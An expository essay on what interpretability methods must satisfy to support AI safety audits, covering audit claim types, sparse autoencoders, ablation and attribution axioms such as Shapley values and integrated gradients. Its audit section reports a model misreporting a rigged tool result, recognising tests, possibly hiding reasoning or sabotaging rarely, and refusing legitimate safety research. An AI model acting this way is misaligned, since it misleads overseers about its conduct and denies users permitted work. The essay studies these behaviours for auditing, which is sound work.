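# Formal Properties an Interpretability Method Needs Before It Can Support an AI Safety Audit

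## What is a safety audit, and what does it ask of an explanation?

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. It is needed because engineers design the training procedure for a neural network, but the procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can tell what those numbers are for just by reading them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They say the gap matters for safety because the usual behavioural measures, such as hiring people to provoke bad outputs, are not robust against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing something else.

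A safety audit is an investigation that ends in a claim about whether a model is safe in some stated respect, for example that it does not sabotage the code it writes. Either the developer's own staff or outsiders may carry it out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word more narrowly, for third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information such as model internals. They grade audits by four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where the auditor relies on what the company provides to a highest level where the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

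The wider sense of "audit" fits better here because interpretability evidence can be used in both internal and external audits and can fail in the same ways in both. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outside assessors with methodological independence and specialised expertise, but neither advantage makes a misleading explanation more accurate.

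### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes the audit before its release in February 2026. Much of the evidence was behavioural. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of it doing so. The institute also found that, when asked which of two conversations was a test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment because the model talked openly about evaluation so often in preliminary runs. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, which is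 one reason to examine its internals as well as its behaviour.

In this audit, the auditors used interpretability to investigate why the model misreported a tool's result. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The auditors first found internal patterns that Anthropic associates with bugs and with deception, so they asked whether the model meant to deceive. They then computed an attribution graph, a map of which internal patterns promoted which others in producing a particular output. According to the graph, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that earlier result outweighed the tool's 492. Patterns associated with deception became active on the words after the false report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not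 planned to deceive and that it registered the discrepancy afterwards.

Ten months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also reports that the team now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months over its older aim of fully explaining networks. One motive is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no visible reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced the same change for Google DeepMind's team a year before.

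### Influence, mechanism and absence

How much an auditor can rely on a finding depends on the type of claim it supports. Three types are common in audits, and each requires different evidence.

An influence claim has the form "this input feature affected this output". Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested whether the word "vodka" was responsible by changing it to "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, so the word was not necessary on that input. The claim concerns one input and one comparison. A different comparison, such as deleting the whole clause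 about drinking, could give a different answer, and both answers could be right.

A mechanism claim has the form "the model computes this answer in this way". One example is the claim that the model took 491 from an earlier calculation. It goes further than a claim of influence because it names intermediate steps, and each step implies a prediction. If the earlier calculation had come out as 487, the model should have been inclined to report 487. The Russian reply also led to a mechanism claim. Descriptions of the model's internal state mentioned Russian as early as the word "next", well before "vodka", and the same early commitment to a language appeared in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original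 language.

An absence claim has the form "the model has no hidden behaviour of this kind", and an audit exists mostly to check such claims. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 very unlikely to pose a significant risk of catastrophe through intentional sabotage, a verdict that depends on many absence claims. One is that the model does not reason secretly by hiding information in the wording of its visible reasoning. To test this, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing would have erased most hidden content, yet the two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition. Anthropic drew the suitably narrow conclusion that most of the information the model uses on maths tasks is likely human-understandable.

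Let f be the model, x an input, D the set of inputs the model may meet after release, and B the bad behaviour. An influence claim is about f at a single x. A mechanism claim is about the steps inside f, over whatever range of inputs the claimant specifies. An absence claim says that f does not do B for any x in D. One counterexample refutes an absence claim, but no finite set of clean tests proves it unless the auditor also has some reason to think that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. The UK AI Security Institute qualified its own result in this way, warning that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only after a trigger or when it is confident of escaping detection.

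People can slip from one kind of interpretability claim to another without noticing. When Opus 4.6 refused a legitimate request for help with safety research, Anthropic worried that its odd justification was a cover story. The auditors found no internal patterns for concealment or false excuses at those points, apart from ones that the user's request had already set off, and counted this as evidence against the worry. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the tool has a pattern for concealment and that this pattern would have been active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that tools of this type can have unpredictable gaps in coverage.

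### What explanations are made of

A method divides the input into units called input features. For a language model, these are usually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "vodka" is one token or a few. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. In a made-up example, an attribution for the Russian reply gives 0.3 to "next room" and 0.05 to "vodka".

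The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them to lay readers as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. For example, the list at one middle layer when the model reads "next" is an activation. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. In the arithmetic case, the circuit would be the components that calculate 491 while the model reads the question and those that carry the result forward to the reply.

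Circuits in a large network are hard to read because a single component usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a replacement network, a sparser and more readable network that stands in for part of the model. The commonest type is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activation h as an approximate sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

in which the d's are fixed directions learned from data and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given input. A transcoder is similar, but imitates what a piece of the network does to its input. For Opus 4.6 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers call the directions "features" as well, which invites confusion with input features, and they name each one after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A "deception feature" is a direction to which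 somebody, or some other model, has attached the label "deception".

The newest kind of explanation is a text description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce one with a pair of language models. The first turns the activation h into a passage of text z, and the second rebuilds h from z alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and the rebuilt version, and the finished pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance. At the word after the false "491", one such description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Nothing in the objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers instead rely on first training both models on ordinary summaries and on a penalty that discourages drift.

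### Ablation

To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces a component's activation with something else and measures the change in output:

effect = f(x) − f(x, with a replaced by a′)

The replacement a′ may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and the choice affects the result. If the component is never zero in normal operation, setting it to zero can break the network for reasons unrelated to the question. An average removes what is specific to this input, but it can also be unrealistic. A value from another input is one the component actually takes, but the result then depends on which input the researcher picked. In the arithmetic case, one could overwrite the activations that carry the early result with those from a problem whose answer is 487, and see whether the model outputs 487.

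A null result needs careful interpretation. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, ablating just one of them leaves the output unchanged, even though the output depends on the pair.

Anthropic used a gentler intervention to study how much Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The auditors recorded activations on paired prompts, one describing a test and one an ordinary conversation, took the difference, and subtracted a small multiple of it from the model's activations as it ran. In automated audits, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Directions unrelated to testing had much smaller effects. Without that control, the auditors could not have distinguished the effect of suspicion from the effect of altering the activations at all.

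### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model gives a false report, and features labeled "deception" activate. The explanation that the model lied on purpose is highly plausible, but according to Anthropic's evidence it gets the order of events wrong. The attribution graph used to correct it comes from a method that works through a replacement network, so the graph's faithfulness can also be questioned.

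The problem is acute for text descriptions because they are so readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a passage about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage. The descriptions were generally more accurate about themes than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, which can be checked directly. There is usually nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model believes or intends. The descriptions also agreed strongly with the features of sparse autoencoders, which is some reassurance, but two methods applied to the same activations can make the same mistake.

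### Axioms, theorems and benchmark scores

In this field, an axiom is a precisely stated property that an explanation method must have for every model, or for every model in a stated class. An attribution compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, which is a reference input or a distribution of them. A method satisfies the axiom of completeness if its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs on the two. For example, if the probability of a Russian reply is 0.9 on the real message and 0.2 on the baseline, the words' attributions must sum to 0.7.

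Researchers choose axioms because they seem reasonable, without proving them. They then prove that a certain method satisfies a certain axiom, that only one method satisfies a whole list of axioms, or that no method can satisfy two given axioms at once. These theorems are only as useful as the axioms in them. For example, a method that gives the entire 0.7 to the first word of every message and zero to the rest satisfies completeness on every model, but it is useless to an auditor.

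A benchmark score records how often a method succeeded on a finite set of cases with known answers. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents with access to text descriptions beat the baselines at finding the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Such a score is direct evidence that a tool helps with a real task, but it may not carry over to a model unlike those in the benchmark. An axiom holds throughout its class, though the property it concerns may have little to do with the audit.

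### Two words with several meanings

"Completeness" and "sensitivity" each have several meanings in this literature, and some of those meanings conflict. An auditor who reads that a tool has high sensitivity may not know whether it catches most hidden behaviours or whether its output changes sharply when a user adds a comma. The table gives each meaning its own name.

| Word in the literature | Meaning | Name from here on |
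| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output | Completeness |
| Completeness | The claimed circuit leaves out nothing that also contributes to the behaviour | Circuit completeness |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Sensitivity |
| Sensitivity | How far an explanation moves when the input changes slightly | Instability |
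| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that a detector catches | Detection rate |

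## Which axioms define feature attribution, and how much do they settle?

To put a number on an influence claim, somebody has to decide how to share out a difference. Take a model with two input features whose output is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂²

The output is 1 at the input x = (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline x′ = (0, 0). A feature attribution has to divide that difference of 1 between the two features. One could split it equally, because setting either feature to zero makes the output 0, or give the second feature more, because the model multiplies by it twice. The two best-known axiomatic methods, the Shapley value and integrated gradients, give different answers here, although both satisfy every axiom on the usual list.

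### Six axioms

Most later work starts from the list of axioms that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) assembled in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In the table, Aᵢ(f) is the credit a method gives to feature i of input x, compared with the baseline x′.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The credits add up to the output minus the baseline output | Σᵢ Aᵢ(f) = f(x) − f(x′) |
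| Sensitivity | A feature that alone changes the output gets some credit | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(f) ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | A feature the model never uses gets none | If f does not depend on xᵢ, then Aᵢ(f) = 0 |
| Linearity | Credits for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the credits | Aᵢ(af + bg) = a·Aᵢ(f) + b·Aᵢ(g) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit | If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(f) = Aⱼ(f) |
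| Implementation invariance | Only the function counts, however the network computes it | If f(z) = g(z) for every z, then Aᵢ(f) = Aᵢ(g) |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom "sensitivity(b)", which some later writers shorten to "sensitivity". A claim that a method is "sensitive" may therefore mean only that it assigns zero attribution to features the model doesn't use.

The axioms rule out some popular methods. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. It violates sensitivity on the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the change.

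Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid the flat spots by passing finite differences instead of gradients back through the layers. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the result can depend on how the network splits the calculation into layers, which breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training can reach different parameters for the same function depending on something as arbitrary as the starting point, and that attributions should not differ for such a reason.

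### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To apply his answer to a model, treat the features as players. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the change in output when the features in S take their actual values and all the others stay at the baseline:

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′)

With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

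φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already in S. The first is a weight, namely the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. In other words: shuffle the features, switch them one at a time from baseline to actual value, note how much the output moves when i switches, and average over all the orders.

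With two features there are two orders. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at f(1, 0) = 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1. If x₂ switches first, the output stays at f(0, 1) = 0, and switching x₁ then raises it to 1. Each feature adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each gets 1/2.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies his axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists these as symmetry, linearity, and an "efficiency" axiom that combines completeness with dummy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof. In a game that pays 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise, dummy gives nothing to players outside T, while symmetry and completeness require an equal share, 1/|T|, for each player inside it. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in all games. The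 example above is such a game, with T = {1, 2}, so the equal split follows directly.

The theorem is about the game v, though, which contains much less information than the model. With two features, v consists of four numbers, here 0, 0, 0 and 1. The models x₁·x₂, x₁·x₂² and x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ all produce these numbers at this input and baseline, so they get the same Shapley values. The two features are interchangeable in v even when they are not interchangeable in f. Shapley's axioms also apply only after someone has chosen v. One option is to fill in absent features from a single baseline. Others average over data, either ignoring the correlations between features (interventional values) or respecting them (conditional values).

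### Integrated gradients

Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. The analogue for a model is to cut each feature's move from baseline to actual value into tiny steps, and to move all the features together. Sundararajan and colleagues brought this rule to neural networks under the name of integrated gradients:

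IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point on the line, the partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. The integral averages that rate along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature i from baseline to input.

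In the example, the line consists of the points (α, α). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂², which equals α² on the line and integrates to 1/3 from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 2α² on the line and integrates to 2/3. So integrated gradients attributes 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

The sum is 1, as it must be. By the chain rule, the derivatives multiplied by the distances add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(x′). But the Shapley values also sum to 1, so completeness does not distinguish the two methods. Symmetry does not distinguish them either, because swapping the features changes f. Sundararajan and colleagues gave a similar example, the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the feature that limits the output, while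 the Shapley value gives each feature half. They called preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

A practical reason to prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value is that it takes less computation. Computing the exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of the d features, and even a 100 by 100 pixel image has d = 10,000. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. Sampling orderings of the features gives an estimate of the Shapley value, but each ordering takes as many runs of the model as there are features.

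### Friedman's theorem and the missing axiom

The two methods belong to one family. A path method picks a curve γ(t) that runs from x′ at t = 0 to x at t = 1, and gives feature i the credit

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

A path attribution method moves from a baseline to the input and credits feature i with the part of the change in output that comes from the movement of xᵢ. Integrated gradients uses the straight line between the two points. The baseline Shapley value averages the credits over the d! paths that change one feature at a time. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path that moves x₁ first gives the credits (0, 1), and the path that moves x₂ first gives (1, 0).

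Every path method and every weighted average of path methods satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. If the path that moves x₂ first has weight w and the other path has weight 1 − w, the credits are (w, 1 − w). These four axioms therefore allow any division of the credit between the two features.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that no method outside this family satisfies the four axioms. They did not prove this themselves but relied on Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), which proved that the additive ways of dividing a project's cost among its users are sums of path methods.

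Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's assumptions do not fit neural networks. In Friedman's setting, the cost never falls when a user demands more, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be able to go negative. With negative attributions allowed, the claim is false, because paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms.

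Suppose the path in the example runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1) again. The extra lap around the square gives x₁ a credit of −1 and x₂ a credit of 2, which still sum to 1. A second extra lap gives −2 and 3. Raising x₁ never lowers this model's output anywhere on the square, so a negative credit for x₁ makes no sense, yet all four axioms allow it.

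Lundstrom and colleagues corrected another claim in the 2017 paper, that completeness implies sensitivity. The paper argued that if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. This assumes that unchanged features get nothing, which completeness does not require. Take f = x₁(1 − x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 0). Only x₁ has changed, and the output has risen from 0 to 1. A path that first raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0 gives all of the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, yet the attribution is complete. The implication does hold for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, because a feature with the same value at both ends never moves. Sarpong and Commey still repeated the error in their survey four years later.

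The repair is an additional axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones, then no feature may get negative credit. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that, for smooth models, the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a steep enough linear function to the model to make it non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to take the added part away again. They extended the result to networks with ReLU units, provided that the attribution exists and the paths mostly avoid the kinks. (For max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), every point is a kink, and integrated gradients has no value.)

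In the example, the new axiom rules out −1 and 2 but allows every split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) likewise places the remaining freedom in the choice of path, because axioms determine the formula once a path is fixed.

### What it takes to single out integrated gradients

Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that symmetry does not single out the straight-line path, contrary to what the 2017 paper argued. Symmetry applies only when two features have the same value and the same baseline, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others.

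Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that do single it out.

| Methods in the running | Axioms shared with rivals | What singles out integrated gradients | What that requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotone path methods | Those that all monotone paths satisfy | Symmetry plus affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the credits alone |
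| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to each feature's size |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy (and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks) | Symmetric monotonicity | A feature to which the output responds at least as steeply everywhere gets at least as much credit per unit of change |
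| All baseline methods, on models that have Taylor series | Credits for a model's Taylor approximations converge to the credits for the model | A rule for products of powers | Credit is proportional to the exponents |

A second example shows what proportionality and symmetric monotonicity add. Let f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0), which gives an output of 27. Integrated gradients attributes 9 to x₁ and 18 to x₂, in proportion to their values. The Shapley value gives 10 and 17. The output is equally sensitive to both features at every point, yet the Shapley attribution per unit of change is 10 for x₁ and only 8.5 for x₂. Anyone who objects to this difference has a reason to prefer integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality at first seems more sensible for paying out returns to investors than for explaining a model.

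The rule for powers comes closest to the original question but helps least. For x₁·x₂², it stipulates that x₁ gets 1/3 of the credit and x₂ gets 2/3, so using it to justify that split would be circular. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the rule with x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, where they think an equal split looks naive. Their view is reasonable if credit should reflect how steeply the output responds to each feature. But exponents don't matter to an auditor who wants to know what removing a feature would do, since removing either one takes the output to zero.

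Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method. They expect that axioms suited to other purposes would exclude integrated gradients, and economists have already proved that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property. The choice of axioms also depends on the purpose when researchers attribute one layer's activations to the layer before. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on this use of integrated gradients, adds the axiom that, in coordinates chosen so that the activation vector lies along one axis, that axis must get all the credit. This axiom suits activations because they have no natural coordinates, but it would be odd for words in a prompt. The proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it also needs non-decreasing positivity.

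### The baseline

So far the baseline has been (0, 0). Here are the credits for x₁ and x₂ in the first example with other baselines, using the same model and input.

| Baseline | Difference to explain | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (1/2, 0) | 1 | 1/6, 5/6 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

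Changing the baseline affects the attributions more than changing the method does. In the last two rows, the methods agree exactly, but the two baselines give opposite attributions. None of the attributions is wrong. With the baseline at (1, 0), the attribution explains why the output is 1 rather than what it would be if x₂ were 0, and x₂ accounts for all of that difference.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that we can't avoid choosing a baseline by omitting it, because the axioms then contradict each other. Suppose the credits had to add up to f(x) itself, and consider a model that outputs 5 for every input. The model uses none of its features, so the dummy axiom gives each feature zero credit, and the credits add up to 0 instead of 5. With a baseline x′, the credits must add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 0 for a constant model, so the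 contradiction disappears.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word). But integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black baseline gives every black pixel zero credit, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is awkward for a model that has to recognise a blackbird. Re-encoding the inputs by adding a constant to all of them also changes which input zero represents. For text, the straight line from the zero vector to the embedding of "vodka" passes through points that represent no word, where the model's behaviour has little to do with anything in its training data.

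Choosing a baseline is also difficult for layers inside a network. Apollo Research considered using each layer's average activation, but feeding one layer's average into the next does not generally produce the next layer's average, so the credits stop adding up from layer to layer. Apollo Research's post reports no principled way to choose a baseline.

Measurements on real networks confirm that the choice of baseline matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID scores for 500 photographs and a standard image classifier. DiffID is computed by inserting and deleting pixels in order of their credit, and higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.1564 with a black baseline, 0.2720 with an average colour and 0.3036 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied by only 0.0316 across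 baselines.

Picking the baseline with the best score on a pixel-deletion test still depends on a choice of baseline, because the test must replace the deleted pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of replacement affects how methods rank, even for linear models. Integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros, but different methods score best when it replaces them with random noise.

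Another common remedy is to average over many baselines, such as a sample of the training data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the axioms carry over in adapted form, with the credits adding up to f(x) minus the average baseline output. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it also combines credits that answer different questions. In the example, giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) equal weight produces credits of 1/2 and 1/2, which neither baseline produces alone. An auditor who reports a feature's credit should therefore say which comparison produced it.

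### Bookkeeping and truth

Completeness, linearity and symmetry are mostly consistency requirements, so a method can satisfy all three and still credit the wrong feature. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among features. Linearity requires attributions to be consistent across models, and symmetry requires the same across interchangeable features within a model.

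Sensitivity and dummy each tie a feature's credit to what the model does. An auditor can check sensitivity directly by running the model on two inputs that differ in one feature. If a method satisfies dummy and gives a feature non-zero credit, the model must depend on that feature for at least some inputs. With integrated gradients, non-zero credit also means that the output responds to the feature somewhere on the line between baseline and input. Zero credit doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. For example, with the baseline at (1, 0), x₁ gets zero credit in a model that multiplies by it. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved a much more general limit on what an auditor can infer from credits.

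The axioms settle more in combination. A method that gives every feature of every model zero credit satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and implementation invariance, but violates completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that completeness and dummy together fix the credits for any model that uses a single feature, because that feature must get the whole difference. With linearity added, the axioms fix the credits for every model that is a sum of one-feature functions, such as 3x₁ + x₂². Methods that satisfy all three axioms can therefore disagree only about interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Language models have many interactions, since the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

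Implementation invariance requires two models that give the same output on every input to receive identical attributions, even if one works out 491 before it calls the code tool and the other does so afterwards. A method that satisfies this axiom can support an influence claim, but it cannot support a mechanism claim that would distinguish those two models.

### Keeping only linearity

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think that the traditional axioms are too restrictive. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method with completeness, dummy and linearity equals the gradient multiplied by x − x′, the input minus the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds in a controlled way to changes in the model, the remainder is small when the model is nearly linear. They suggest that such methods may share the known faults of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as a tendency to pick out edges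 in images. But the remainder can be large for a strongly curved model. For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient multiplied by x − x′ is (1, 2), three times the credits from integrated gradients.

Their alternative keeps linearity from the old list and adds a continuity condition, which requires that as two models' outputs get closer on all inputs, their attributions do too. Integrated gradients fails this condition. Adding the term 0.1·sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) to the model in the example changes no output by more than 0.1, but it shifts the credits by +10 and −10, because the term is zero everywhere on the line but changes steeply there when either input varies alone.

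The construction starts from simple models that output 1 inside some box of inputs and 0 outside it. The user decides how much credit each feature should get for each of these models. Sums of them can approximate any continuous model, so linearity and continuity determine the credits for those models too. Each feature's credit is always a weighted sum or average of the model's outputs over the input space, with a separate set of weights for each feature, some of which may be negative. Different weights reproduce several existing methods.

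Taimeskhanov and Garreau's introductory version uses two features between 0 and 1. It credits x₁ with the average output when x₁ stays fixed and x₂ ranges from 0 to 1. For x₁·x₂² at (1, 1), it gives 1/3 to the first feature and 1/2 to the second. These add up to 5/6, so the method violates completeness. It also violates the dummy axiom, because for the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂, it gives x₂ a credit of 1/2. This 1/2 is meaningful as an average output, but an auditor would be mistaken to read it as evidence that x₂ influences the model.

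Other weights behave differently, and the framework doesn't determine which to use. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose choosing the weights that score best on a metric, such as the share of important features that the method finds. They acknowledge that this requires models whose important features are already known.

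## Should an attribution be true to the model or true to the data?

A Shapley value depends on which values replace the absent features. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how to draw those values when they come from data rather than from a fixed baseline.

Take a model that reads a person's age and years in work, and suppose that only the age, 20, is present. One could draw the years in work from everybody in the data, which will sometimes produce a 20-year-old with 35 years of experience. Or one could draw them only from the 20-year-olds. For a set S of present features, drawing from everybody gives the interventional value, and drawing from matching people gives the conditional value:

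v_int(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]

v_cond(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) | X = x on S ]

Here X is a random draw from the data. Both formulas preserve the correlations among the absent features. Only the conditional value also preserves their correlations with the present features, so the two values agree when the features are independent. When no features are present, both values equal the average output, which replaces the baseline output.

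### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features.

| Features present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
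| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when x₂ is present alone. The interventional rule then draws x₁ without regard to x₂, so the expected output is the mean of x₁, which is 0. The conditional rule uses what x₂ reveals about x₁. For jointly normal features,

E[x₁ | x₂] = mean of x₁ + (covariance / variance of x₂) · (x₂ − mean of x₂)

which comes to 0 + 0.8 · (1 − 0) = 0.8.

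Averaged over the two possible orders, the interventional credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional credits are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

So x₂ gets 40% of the credit in a model that doesn't use it. At other inputs, the conditional credits are x₁ − 0.4x₂ for x₁ and 0.4x₂ for x₂. At (0, 1), where the output equals its average, they are −0.4 and 0.4, which looks like two opposing effects even though only x₁ affects the output.

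### Two requirements that conflict

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a binary version of this example to prove that a feature can get non-zero conditional credit even if the model doesn't depend on it. They call this a failure of sensitivity, their name for the dummy axiom. Shapley's theorem still holds because his axioms apply to the game v, and x₂ does matter in the conditional game, where adding it raises the value from 0 to 0.8. But the dummy axiom fails for the model f, which is what the auditor cares about.

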